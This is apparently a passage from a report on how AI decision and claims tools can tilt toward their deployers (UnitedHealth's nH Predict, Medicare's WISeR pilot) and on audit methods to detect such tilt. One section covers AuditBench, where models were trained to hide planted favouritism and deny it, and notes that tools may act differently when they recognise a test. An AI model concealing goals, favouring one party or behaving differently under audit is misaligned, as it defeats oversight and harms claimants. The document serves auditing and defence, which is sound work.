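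### A forecast that may have become a limit

nH Predict is a forecasting tool, not a language model. It estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, based on what happened to similar patients. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the insurer that pays for many of the stays. The vendor and the deployer are thus parts of the same company.

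Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict tool instead of doctors to cut off coverage. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, cites reporting by the health news outlet STAT on internal documents from naviHealth. According to that reporting, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days that the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Ross and Herman, writing in STAT, quote a patient advocate who said that companies call the forecast a suggestion but treat it as a "hard-and-fast rule".

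Even an accurate forecast would tilt decisions toward the insurer if the insurer used it as a cutoff for coverage. Suppose three similar patients need 10, 20 and 30 days of care, and the tool forecasts the average, 20 days, for each of them. If coverage stops on day 20, the third patient loses 10 days, but the first still goes home on day 10, so the average covered stay falls from 20 days to about 17. A test of the forecast's accuracy wouldn't detect this, because the tilt comes from how the insurer uses the forecast.

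UnitedHealth denies using the tool in this way. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that nurses and therapists who coordinate care can approve coverage but not refuse it. If they can't tell whether a case meets Medicare's criteria, the company says, a doctor reviews it individually, without relying on nH Predict. It says the coordinators use the tool to plan for the patient's return home and to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs care.

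If this account is accurate, a doctor makes every refusal, but the forecast could still affect the number of refusals. Earlier reviews give doctors more opportunities to end coverage, much as EviCore's threshold gives its staff more requests that they could refuse. The public record doesn't show whether this happened.

The 90% error rate often quoted for nH Predict is misleading. Potter explains that the figure comes from the lawsuit and refers to the share of appeals that patients won. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so 100,000 refusals would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. This doesn't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, because patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. The figures do suggest that appeals were a poor safeguard, since hardly anyone used them.

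A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites this finding as a reason to let the plaintiffs see older documents. But naviHealth also took on wider management of this care for UnitedHealth at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict's forecasts alone.

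The case is still far from a verdict. The court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool's goals, its expected savings and staff incentives. The order did not cover the tool's source code or the data behind it, which an auditor would want most.

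The plaintiffs also argue, in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that customers would have paid less for their insurance if they had known how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). No court had yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

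### Medicare vendors that earn money from refusals

Since January 2026, a US government pilot called WISeR has paid six technology companies to review requests for 13 medical services in six states. The pilot covers traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, which had rarely required advance approval. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose the companies and invited them to use AI. CMS said in its request for applications that the pilot aimed to reduce spending on services that may be fraudulent, wasteful or of little value to patients.

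Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can receive a share of what Medicare would typically have spent on a service only if it refuses the request and the refusal stands. By contrast, the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. Those contractors generally pay claims that a WISeR company has approved in advance and deny those it has not (Congressional Record, 2026).

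CMS has built several safeguards into the pilot. The rules for what Medicare covers haven't changed, and a clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and the company earns at most one payment per patient for a given service. It loses the payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions, reduces payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can remove a company from the pilot.

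The threat of losing an appeal is limited because doctors can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. If the patient gives up on the treatment, there is nothing to appeal and the company keeps its payment.

Low quality scores also reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for records of the pilot. Suppose a company makes 1,000 justified refusals and adds 200 unjustified ones, of which doctors overturn 20. It earns 1,180 payments instead of 1,000. Even if CMS cuts every payment by 10%, the company earns about 6% more than it would have from the justified refusals at full pay. In this invented example, the pay cut alone wouldn't deter the company, though it would also risk losing its place in the pilot.

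The early results are mixed. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". But Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, planned to act against its financial interest. It told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was.

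In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). Human reviewers thus reversed more than half of the initial non-approvals. The 84% was still below the national rate of 92% in Medicare Advantage, but CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a lower approval rate could be correct.

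Hanson notes that CMS's letters to the companies don't establish that patients lost care they needed. The companies that replied blamed the rushed launch for problems such as backlogs and missing decision letters. In June, members of Congress asked CMS for rates of refusal, appeal and reversal (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Those figures would help show whether patients lost needed care, though they would miss patients who gave up. The pilot was still running as of early December.

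Under WISeR, the software could drift toward refusal even without a law or setting that openly favours it, because each company adjusts its own software and can see which versions earn it more money. But nobody has published a comparison of the software's decisions over time, so there is no direct evidence that this has happened.

### When an outsider pays to shape the advice

In the insurance cases, the company that benefits is the one that uses the software or hires the firm that runs it. In the case of Practice Fusion, a US maker of electronic medical records software, the money came from an outside company. Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer, which paid nearly $1 million to sponsor an alert about pain treatment that appeared to doctors as they saw patients. The manufacturer's marketing staff helped design the alert. In January 2020 the US Justice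 Department announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations.

The alert was ordinary software, not an AI model, and it advised on treatment instead of deciding disputes. The case is still useful because the company admitted the misconduct. There was also a payment and an agreement about what it was for, so nobody had to infer bias from prescribing figures. An insurer that tunes its own software to reduce spending leaves no such evidence, and some of that tuning is legitimate cost control.

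The doctors who used Practice Fusion's software were also in a different position from an insurer, because they had no reason to want a drug company's marketing in their medical advice. They could have objected if they had known about it. Checking who chose and configured the software would not have revealed the problem, because the drug company was neither the vendor nor the deployer. Similarly, an arbitration body that buys an AI model might not know that one of the body's frequent customers had paid the vendor, although there is no evidence that this has happened.

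### Neutral forums and their missing results

Lemon's disputes are the only example here in which decisions shifted in a company's favor without anyone choosing a setting or having a financial reason to shift them. This kind of shift is probably the more immediate risk for neutral forums such as the AAA, where neither party can configure the tool. Deliberate configuration is a greater concern with insurers' own tools.

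Ast and colleagues propose that forums disclose which model and version decided each case, and that parties be able to challenge a model as they can challenge an arbitrator. With disclosure, a losing consumer would at least know that the model had changed. To judge whether the change mattered, the consumer would also need to know how often each version had ruled for companies and for consumers.

No AI arbitration provider seems to publish such figures. The AAA advertises how much time and money its AI Arbitrator saves, but not how often contractors, owners or homeowners win. The tool is so new that its win rates might not mean much yet. The AAA already publishes the results of its consumer and employment cases, so it could include these figures there if it extended the tool to such disputes. Researchers could then compare AI-drafted awards with others if each entry also recorded whether AI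 drafted the award and, if so, which version.

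## Audits that test the tool on controlled cases

An auditor who can run a decision aid doesn't need published win rates. The auditor can change one thing about a set of cases or the tool and see whether the decisions change. Because the evidence stays the same, a company can't come out ahead just by having better cases. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested language models for 12 kinds of bias this way, for example by adding a fake citation to the worse of two answers and checking whether the model preferred it.

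Most of the research below is about language models that grade answers or classify text, not adjudicators, so it is more useful for designing an audit than for predicting its results.

### Party-swap tests

In a party-swap test, the measure of tilt is the average change in the decision when the auditor exchanges the parties' names, their roles or the side the user is on. Suppose two building firms dispute an unpaid invoice and one of them is the deployer's best customer. The auditor exchanges the two names throughout the file. For *n* such cases,

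average change = (1/n) × Σ (award when the customer is the claimant − award when the customer is the respondent)

If the tool awards $52,000 when the claimant has the customer's name and $48,000 when the respondent does, the customer gains about $2,000 per case. The $4,000 difference between the awards counts the favour twice, once with the customer as claimant and once as respondent.

Swapping the parties is awkward when a consumer faces a company, because it can produce a file in which a bank complains about a charge on its personal card. The auditor can instead give the company the name of an unrelated competitor, or change which side the prompt calls "my side", as Christian and Mazor did. A similar problem arose in hospital triage, where *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped patients' names and gender but kept their symptoms and history. It left out 22 cases, such as pregnancies, where the swap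 was implausible. For more realistic files, *LLMs on Trial* (2025) starts from real court documents and edits only the sentences that state a particular fact about a party.

Swapping the claimant and the respondent needs more care because they usually bear different burdens of proof. Suppose a customer and a bank disagree about a $60 card payment and the evidence is evenly balanced. If the customer claims a refund, the customer has to prove the claim and loses. But if the bank has already refunded the money and sues to get it back, the burden of proof falls on the bank, which then loses. A neutral tool would therefore decide for the bank in the first case and the customer in the second, and an auditor who simply swapped the roles would mistake the effect of the burden of proof for bias.

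The auditor can avoid this by keeping the roles fixed and exchanging only the names. Alternatively, the auditor can run the same role swap on two parties with no connection to the deployer and subtract the result. This would also remove the effect of a general preference for one role, like the preference for complainants that *DRAssist* found in domain-name disputes.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 5,600 pairs of prompts about one country attacking another, with the two countries swapped within each pair. Another model scored how unevenly each pair of answers treated the countries, from 0 to 15. The answers differed somewhat even when the researchers only reworded the opening sentence. Swapping countries in conflict or tension added 1.24 points to that baseline, while swapping the controls, which were fictional or uncontested countries, added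 0.57. An auditor of a decision aid could use invented companies as controls.

Abboud and colleagues also counted answers in which a model refused the task or rejected the scenario as false. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs involving rivals. A claims tool could similarly ask for more documents, or decline to decide, only when the deployer stands to lose, and an auditor who looked only at finished decisions would miss this.

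An average near zero can also hide large changes in both directions. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes tests in which models scored identical texts under different labels. In an early analysis of only four texts, the share of the label's effect that was the same for every text was 57%, 19% and 62% for three models. The rest depended on the text. The auditor should also report the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, and compare it with the changes that occur when the same case is rerun unaltered.

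If parties can object to a draft, the test should include objections. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that when nine leading models classified texts and then faced scripted objections, they changed 25–71% of their verdicts. Where the right answer was known, the changes usually made the verdicts worse. An auditor could submit the same objection on behalf of each side and compare how often the tool changes its verdict.

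### Blinding tests

In a blinding test, the auditor runs each case twice, once with the deployer's identity visible and once with it removed. The tilt is the average award to claimants when the identity is removed, minus the average when it is visible. The auditor has to remove the identity from the system prompt as well as the case file, since So and Imas found that naming the person a model reports to could alone shift its advice.

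Removing an insurer's name from a file doesn't always hide who the insurer is, because a letterhead, a standard clause or the format of a policy number can also identify it. Christian and Mazor found that when GPT-4.1 rewrote prompts to hide a person's gender, it left gendered pronouns in 18% or 33% of them, depending on the instruction. The auditor can check the blinding by asking someone to guess the deployer from the edited files.

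### A tilted tool that passes both tests

Party swaps and blinding detect whether a tool reacts to who the parties are, but they can miss a rule that always helps the same side for another reason.

Suppose a card company deploys a tool that favours whichever side holds the records. In 200 disputes about unauthorised payments, the company hasn't produced its login records. A neutral panel would find for the customer in 120 of them, because the company could have produced the records if they supported its case. The tool treats the company's account as true and finds for the customer in only 40.

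The tool favours whichever side holds the records. Replacing the company's name with a competitor's, or hiding it, doesn't change the tool's decision, because the company in the edited file still holds the records. An invented case in which the customer holds them would make the tool look fair, because it would then favour the customer. But in real cases the company always holds them, so this rule makes customers lose 80 of the 200 disputes. The rule is tilt if the company's interest explains it.

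Opus 4.8's ruling against the Lemon customer with the dormant card shows what such a rule might look like. According to Wolters Kluwer, the model reasoned that a payment to a legitimate processor was more consistent with a data breach elsewhere than with a proven failure by Lemon. That reasoning doesn't depend on Lemon's name, so swapping the parties' names would probably not have changed the result.

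An auditor with a fixed list of biases would have to think of this rule in advance. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tried to automate the search. One model rewrites wrong answers to make them more appealing to the model under test, studies that model's explanations for its mistakes, and proposes new biases to try. Starting from seven known biases, the researchers found between 14 and 48 in each of seven small open models. Their method accepts any bias that raises the error rate at all, so some of these may be due to chance. A similar search could use disputes and vary which side holds each document, though nobody seems to have tried this.

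### Configuration tests

A configuration test compares the deployed tool with the same base model without the deployer's prompt or fine-tuning. It can reveal a strict rule about records or paperwork even if the rule doesn't name anyone. The base model still needs a short neutral prompt that sets out the law and the contract, or the auditor will mistake answers produced without that information for a neutral position.

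The auditor should test the prompt and the fine-tuning both separately and together. In this invented example, the figures show how often claimants win:

| | Neutral prompt | Deployer's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 40% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned model | 36% | 30% |

The prompt alone lowers claimants' win rate by 3 percentage points and the fine-tuning alone lowers it by 4, but together they lower it by 10. An auditor who added the separate effects would expect claimants to win 33% of cases, when they actually win 30%.

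Fine-tuning may have corrected real mistakes, so a difference isn't necessarily tilt. Experts would need to read the cases where the decision changed, but these may be a small share of the total. The test also can't detect a tilt that comes from the choice of base model.

An auditor who has the weights of both the base model and its fine-tuned version can look for changes without knowing which cases would reveal them. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method that compares the probabilities the two models give to each possible next word, then collects the words whose probabilities changed most. These words can reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning even when the models are run on text unrelated to it. If the list for a claims tool were full of words about exaggeration and fraud, the auditor would know what to test next.

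Comparing only the models' written answers is easier but less dependable. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that this method revealed undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini. But when the method was tried on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman, it missed that assumption and found side effects such as shorter answers instead.

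### Reference tests

A reference test compares the tool with a balanced panel of experts who decide the same cases. It measures tilt as the panel's average award to claimants minus the tool's. It is the only one of these tests that can measure a tilt from every source, including the choice of base model. A balanced panel might have equal numbers of lawyers who usually represent claimants and lawyers who usually represent companies. The panelists shouldn't know who deployed the tool or see its decisions before making their own.

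The result depends on who is on the panel, because experts often disagree about what an injury is worth. A gap between the panel and the tool also doesn't show its cause, since a model might be stricter than the experts without any influence from the deployer. The auditor should therefore run the neutral configuration on the same cases. If the panel finds for claimants in 45% of cases, the neutral configuration in 40% and the deployed tool in 30%, the deployer's changes account for 10 of the 15 percentage points. The other 5 could come from the deployer's choice of model or from a general weakness of such models.

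The tool may give different answers to the same case, so one run per case isn't enough. *Judge AI*, which compares a language model with human judges, estimates how often the model upholds the same war crimes conviction over many runs.

Auditors may want to use language models instead of experts for scoring, especially to check whether summaries favour one side. They then have to test the scoring model as well. In their study of how models discuss their makers' controversies, Finke and Casper checked whether the scoring models favoured their own makers and found no significant sign of it for any of the seven companies. Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from their scoring model, and its scores barely changed.

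### Replay tests

In a replay test, the auditor runs the same set of past cases through each new version of the tool, keeping the cases secret so that the vendor can't tune the tool to them. The auditor measures drift as the share of decisions that moved in the deployer's favor minus the share that moved against it. The auditor has to drop cases affected by changes in the law and replace any case that becomes public.

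A replay detects only drift, so a tool that has always been tilted will pass as long as it stays the same. The table shows which tests would reveal each cause of tilt.

| Cause of the tilt | Party swap | Blinding | Configuration | Reference | Replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model reacts to the deployer's name | Yes | Yes | If the deployer's prompt or fine-tuning causes it | Yes | If the reaction changes |
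| A strict rule in the system prompt | No | No | Yes | Yes | If the rule is new |
| Fine-tuning on one-sided decisions | Only if tied to names | Only if tied to names | Yes | Yes | If the fine-tuning is new |
| The deployer chose the model that pays least | No | No | No | Yes | If the choice is new |

### Telling an update from chance

When Ast and colleagues replayed Lemon's 99 cases, 11 decisions changed and 10 of them moved toward the company. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the 11 changes could have fallen in 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely patterns. In 12 of these, at least 10 changes favour the company, and in another 12 at least 10 favour the consumer. An exact two-sided sign test therefore gives

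p = 24 / 2,048 = 0.012

A result this lopsided would be unlikely if the changes were independent coin tosses. But a single cause can change many decisions in the same run. If a fault during the second run had dropped some customers' attachments, most of the changes would have favoured Lemon whichever version was running. Before blaming the update, the auditor should run the old version, Opus 4.7, again under the same conditions as the new one. If it also decided in favour of only five consumers, the update wouldn't be the cause.

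Repeat runs also show how often to expect a tool's answer to change when the case stays the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave leading models of the time 500 questions from real two-party cases. The models sometimes changed their answer about which party should win when asked the identical question again, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output as predictable as possible.

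Newer models are steadier but still not perfectly consistent. In *Jagged Judges*, simple reruns, random text added to the prompt and reversed arguments changed an average of 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models marked 15 law-exam answers several times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost exactly the same marks each time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied somewhat. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that four of five hosted decision models made the same choice every time when called repeatedly in October, and the fifth did so in 96% of pairs.

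Higher temperatures add much more noise. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% at a temperature of one. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always eliminate the noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the older GPT-4.1-mini still changed 7.9% of its verdicts at that setting.

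If Lemon's disputes were like the tasks in *Jagged Judges*, chance alone would change between two and nine of the 99 decisions. Eleven changes is not much more than that, so the direction of the changes is better evidence than their number.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an update flips 5% of decisions toward the company and 1% away from it, so that the company's win rate rises by 4 points. Let *a* be the share that flips toward the company and *b* the share that flips away. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift with a test at the 5% level, the auditor needs about

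n = [1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, this gives 292 cases. A replay of 99 cases would detect the same shift little more than a third of the time, so finding no significant change in such a small set is weak evidence that a tool hasn't drifted.

Random variation in the tool's decisions makes a shift toward the company much harder to detect. If it flips another 7% of decisions in each direction, the company's win rate still rises by 4 points, but the auditor now needs about 980 cases. Running each case several times and comparing the majority decisions would remove much of this noise. Small samples have also limited research on legal reasoning. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), which tested how models' verdicts change when the legal authority in a case is swapped, reports several uncertainty ranges at least 20 points wide, and most of the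 differences between models weren't statistically distinguishable.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If 50 of the 292 depend on the same contract clause, a new reading of that clause could change the result in all of them, so the auditor needs a variety of clauses as well as enough cases. Testing many types of claim separately also produces false alarms. With 20 types and no real change, an auditor should expect about one significant result at the 5% level.

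### Checking that the model in use is the one that passed

An audit applies only to the version that the auditor tested. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way for outsiders to check whether a hosted model has changed. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to the hosted model, around ten times each, and compares the answers with ones from a trusted copy or an earlier date. Let S(x, y) be the average number of positions at which an answer from x and an answer from y to the same prompt contain the same word or word fragment. Then

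distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

If the model hasn't changed, its old and new answers are as similar to each other as the old answers are among themselves, and the distance between the two groups is close to zero. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the distance each time.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. The test could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code from the way it continued Wikipedia passages, so an auditor may not need to guess which topic a vendor has trained on.

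*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the method rarely detected smaller models running at reduced numerical precision, and that differences in the software serving a model could cause false alarms.

Continuous monitoring can be even cheaper if the service returns the probabilities of the words it generates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI. Two of the providers they contacted replied that they couldn't share details. At GPT-4.1's prices, this monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per model, but only 23% of the services on a popular marketplace returned these probabilities.

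Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected changes to a model without using its output probabilities. They found prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two words, so that even a tiny change to the model can noticeably alter its answers. Including close disputes in a replay set should likewise help auditors notice that a tool has changed, but measuring how much the change matters overall requires a representative sample.

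None of these methods shows whether a change favours anyone, so they are most useful for alerting the auditor to run a replay test. They should monitor the whole tool, not just the underlying model, because the system prompt can change too. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt because of rogue employees or a faulty update.

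### Searching for hidden objectives

Someone could also train a model to favour one customer and to deny doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auditors could detect hidden behaviours in 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

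With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which gave the model many unfinished texts to complete, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped less.

One planted behaviour resembles that of a claims tool that favours a single insurer. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by talking to the model. It did better when it made the model write the user's messages instead of its own replies. The model then wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. With this technique, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

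Audit success depended heavily on how the models were trained. It was lowest, averaging 22.2%, for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against admitting it. A claims tool fine-tuned on past decisions has also learned from examples, although it probably has not been trained to hide what it learned.

An auditor of a decision aid already suspects that the tool favours its deployer and can test that directly. This is a big advantage over the agent in these experiments, which didn't know what it was looking for. The auditor should use each deployer's own prompt and file format, though, in case the model favours only one customer.

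A tool may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Unannounced cases drawn from real traffic are harder to recognise because they look like the tool's ordinary work. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends the same approach for checks on hosted models. For a claims tool, the auditor could change the names and dates in old claims and submit them through the normal intake system, which would require the deployer's cooperation or a regulator's order.

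## Audits that use real outcomes, and who should run them

An insurer's claims tool can pass every test on controlled cases while claimants lose out. Claims staff may leave a medical report out of the file, or a nurse may treat the software's forecast as a limit. Some claimants may give up before the insurer decides their claim. To catch these problems, an auditor has to look at what happened in real cases.

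The scope of an audit matters most when software and people share a decision. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, points out that New York City's law on hiring software doesn't specify whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole decision process. At EviCore, for example, an audit of the software alone would miss any extra refusals that followed a change in the threshold for review.

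No one seems to have published an audit of this kind for an AI adjudicator. The designs below are standard in medicine and economics, and most of the evidence about auditors comes from hiring software.

### Why a win rate can point the wrong way

Suppose an update makes a claims tool stricter with all claimants, especially those who have few documents. Most of the people with few documents hear that claiming is hopeless and stop filing. The claimants' overall win rate then rises, despite the stricter tool.

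| Type of claim | Claimant wins before the update | Claimant wins after the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well documented | 300 of 600 (50%) | 270 of 600 (45%) |
| Poorly documented | 80 of 400 (20%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| All claims | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 272 of 640 (42.5%) |

The number of people who win falls by 108, but anyone who looked only at the win rate would think the tool had become more generous. An auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing payments with a number the tool can't affect, such as the number of policyholders or card transactions.

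Settlements also distort win rates. A company that settles the strong claims against it early will win a larger share of the rest, as the arbitration records suggest. But a company that learns a tool favours it may stop making decent settlement offers. More strong claims then reach a decision, so the tool's bias towards the company may raise the claimants' win rate.

The way parties frame their demands can also affect how often they win. *Does Information about Arbitrators’ Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* (Klement and Neeman, 2013) mentions final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's figure. A party that makes more cautious offers will win more often, even if the arbitrator is neutral.

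### Fairer comparisons

In the cleanest comparison, the intake system randomly assigns each incoming claim to the deployer's version of the tool, a neutrally configured version or a human arbitrator. Each group then gets about the same mix of strong and weak claims, whatever the parties did before filing.

The parties may still react to the assignment. If a company settles more readily when it is assigned a human arbitrator, the cases that reach a decision will differ between the groups. The auditor should therefore keep every claim in its original group and compare the average amount claimants received, including settlements and counting abandoned claims as zero.

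The human arbitrators may also favour frequent customers, so they aren't a neutral standard. Comparing the two configurations gives better evidence of tilt. A lottery also can't show whether a tool discourages people from filing, because those people never enter either group.

Where the parties have a right to choose, they would have to consent to a lottery. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) could run a simpler experiment on cases where both sides have already agreed to use its AI Arbitrator. In a random tenth of these cases, the human arbitrator would write down a decision before seeing the software's analysis or draft. Comparing those decisions with the awards in the other cases would show how much the software influences arbitrators.

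A company can also introduce a new version in a few regions at a time, in random order. Suppose the company's win rate rises from 86% to 91% in the first regions and from 86% to 87% in those still waiting. The new version accounts for about 4 percentage points of the rise in the first regions, if all the regions would otherwise have changed by similar amounts. This design can also detect whether the new version discourages people from making claims, because claims would fall first in the regions that got it first.

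If the company won't change how it handles cases, an auditor can draw a random sample of closed cases and have independent experts decide them again without seeing the original result. Unlike a reference test on the tool alone, this checks the final outcome, including anything the human reviewer did. The sample should include settled and abandoned claims. The experts must be able to ask claimants for missing documents, or they may repeat a mistake caused by an incomplete file.

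Suppose that in 12% of the sampled cases the company won but the experts would have decided for the claimant, and in 6% the claimant won but the experts would have decided for the company. The outcomes then lean toward the company by 6 percentage points relative to the experts' decisions. Part of that gap may reflect the experts' own leanings, so the choice of experts matters here as much as in a reference test.

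### Counting the reviewers' changes

Where people review the software's drafts, keeping a record of their changes takes almost no effort. The AAA could count how often its arbitrators raise the amount in the AI Arbitrator's drafts and how often they lower it.

If arbitrators raised the award in 30 of 200 drafts and lowered it in 10, the drafts would seem to favour respondents, at least by the arbitrators' standards. If that balance shifted after an update, the AAA would have an early warning that the new version drafts awards differently, even if the arbitrators had corrected every award.

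A low number of changes could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody checks them carefully. The experiment with the random tenth would help to distinguish these explanations. If arbitrators who decide first often disagree with the software, while the others approve nearly every draft, the review is probably weak.

The direction of reviewers' changes can reveal a bias in the software only if they review both approvals and refusals. In the WISeR pilot, clinicians review refusals, so their reversals can only help patients. Those reversals alone don't show that the software leans toward refusing care.

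### How many live cases an audit needs

A comparison between two groups of live cases needs many more cases than a replay, because one group may get stronger claims by chance. Let p₁ and p₂ be the company's win rates in the two groups, and p̄ the average of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

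For a rise from 86% to 90%, this gives about 1,030 cases in each group, or 2,060 in total. The replay in the earlier example needed only 292 cases to detect a rise of the same size, because both versions decided the same files.

| Rise in the company's win rate | Cases needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 86% to 88% | 4,430 |
| 86% to 90% | 1,030 |
| 86% to 95% | 165 |

The last row matches the change that Ast, George and Dean found when they replayed Lemon's disputes. A live audit could detect a change that large fairly quickly, but arbitration bodies would struggle to detect smaller ones. The AAA's consumer cases produced about 650 awards a year between 2010 and 2016. At that rate, collecting 2,060 awards would take more than three years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. A large insurer has enough claims to finish much sooner.

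Introducing a version region by region requires even more cases, because claims from one region often share lawyers, doctors and local habits. If each region supplies *m* cases and outcomes within a region have correlation ρ, the auditor has to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 cases per region and a correlation of only 0.01, the total roughly doubles, to about 4,100.

Blind re-decision needs fewer cases because it compares two decisions on the same claim. With the 12% and 6% disagreements above, the formula for replay tests gives a required sample of about 390 cases. If experts charged $500 a case, their reviews would cost $195,000, which a large insurer could easily afford but a small arbitration body might not.

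### Would publishing win rates make decisions fairer?

Publishing a decision-maker's win rate gives the decision-maker a reason to manage it. Klement and Neeman study this in a model of human arbitrators, each of whom can hear up to two cases. Some arbitrators always rule for the same side. The others want to decide correctly but also want the fee from a second case. The parties receive a list of three names, and each can strike one.

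If past decisions are secret, the arbitrators who want to be right have no reason to decide wrongly. If past decisions are public, an arbitrator whom people suspect of favouring employers can clear her name by ruling for an employee, even when the employer is right. Let *b* be the value of the fee to her, where deciding one case correctly is worth 1. When the employer is right, she rules for the employer only if

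P(second case after ruling for the employee) − P(second case after ruling for the employer) ≤ 1 / (1 + b)

If the fee is worth as much to her as one correct decision, she will decide wrongly only if doing so raises her chance of a second case by more than 50 percentage points. If the fee is worth four times as much, a rise of more than 20 points is enough.

Klement and Neeman conclude that publishing arbitrators' records of wins and losses improves accuracy when fees matter little, because the parties can use the records to avoid biased arbitrators. When fees matter a lot, publication can reduce accuracy. An even record is therefore weak evidence of fairness, since an arbitrator may have produced it by deciding some cases wrongly.

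The case for publication is weaker when all the suspected bias favors one side, for instance because companies choose the forum and the forum chooses its arbitrators. The company is then more likely to strike an arbitrator who proves impartial. In this version of the model, decisions stay biased under any selection method unless only the disadvantaged side can strike names.

The vendor of an AI tool could control its published win rate more precisely than any arbitrator could control theirs. If both sides had a say in choosing the tool, the vendor might adjust how it decides close cases, regardless of merit, until companies won a respectable-looking 60% of all cases. If an insurer alone chose the tool, a public ranking could help it find the one with the lowest payouts. Insurers can already learn this from pilots, though, so claimants and regulators would probably learn more from publication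 than insurers would.

Klement and Neeman argue that publishing the accuracy of past decisions would be clearly beneficial, but that this information is hardly ever available for arbitrators. For software, a forum could produce it by having experts re-decide cases blind. Alongside the win rate, the forum could publish how often the experts disagreed with each version of the tool, and in which direction. A vendor that tried to improve its win rate by deciding close cases wrongly would then look worse on accuracy.

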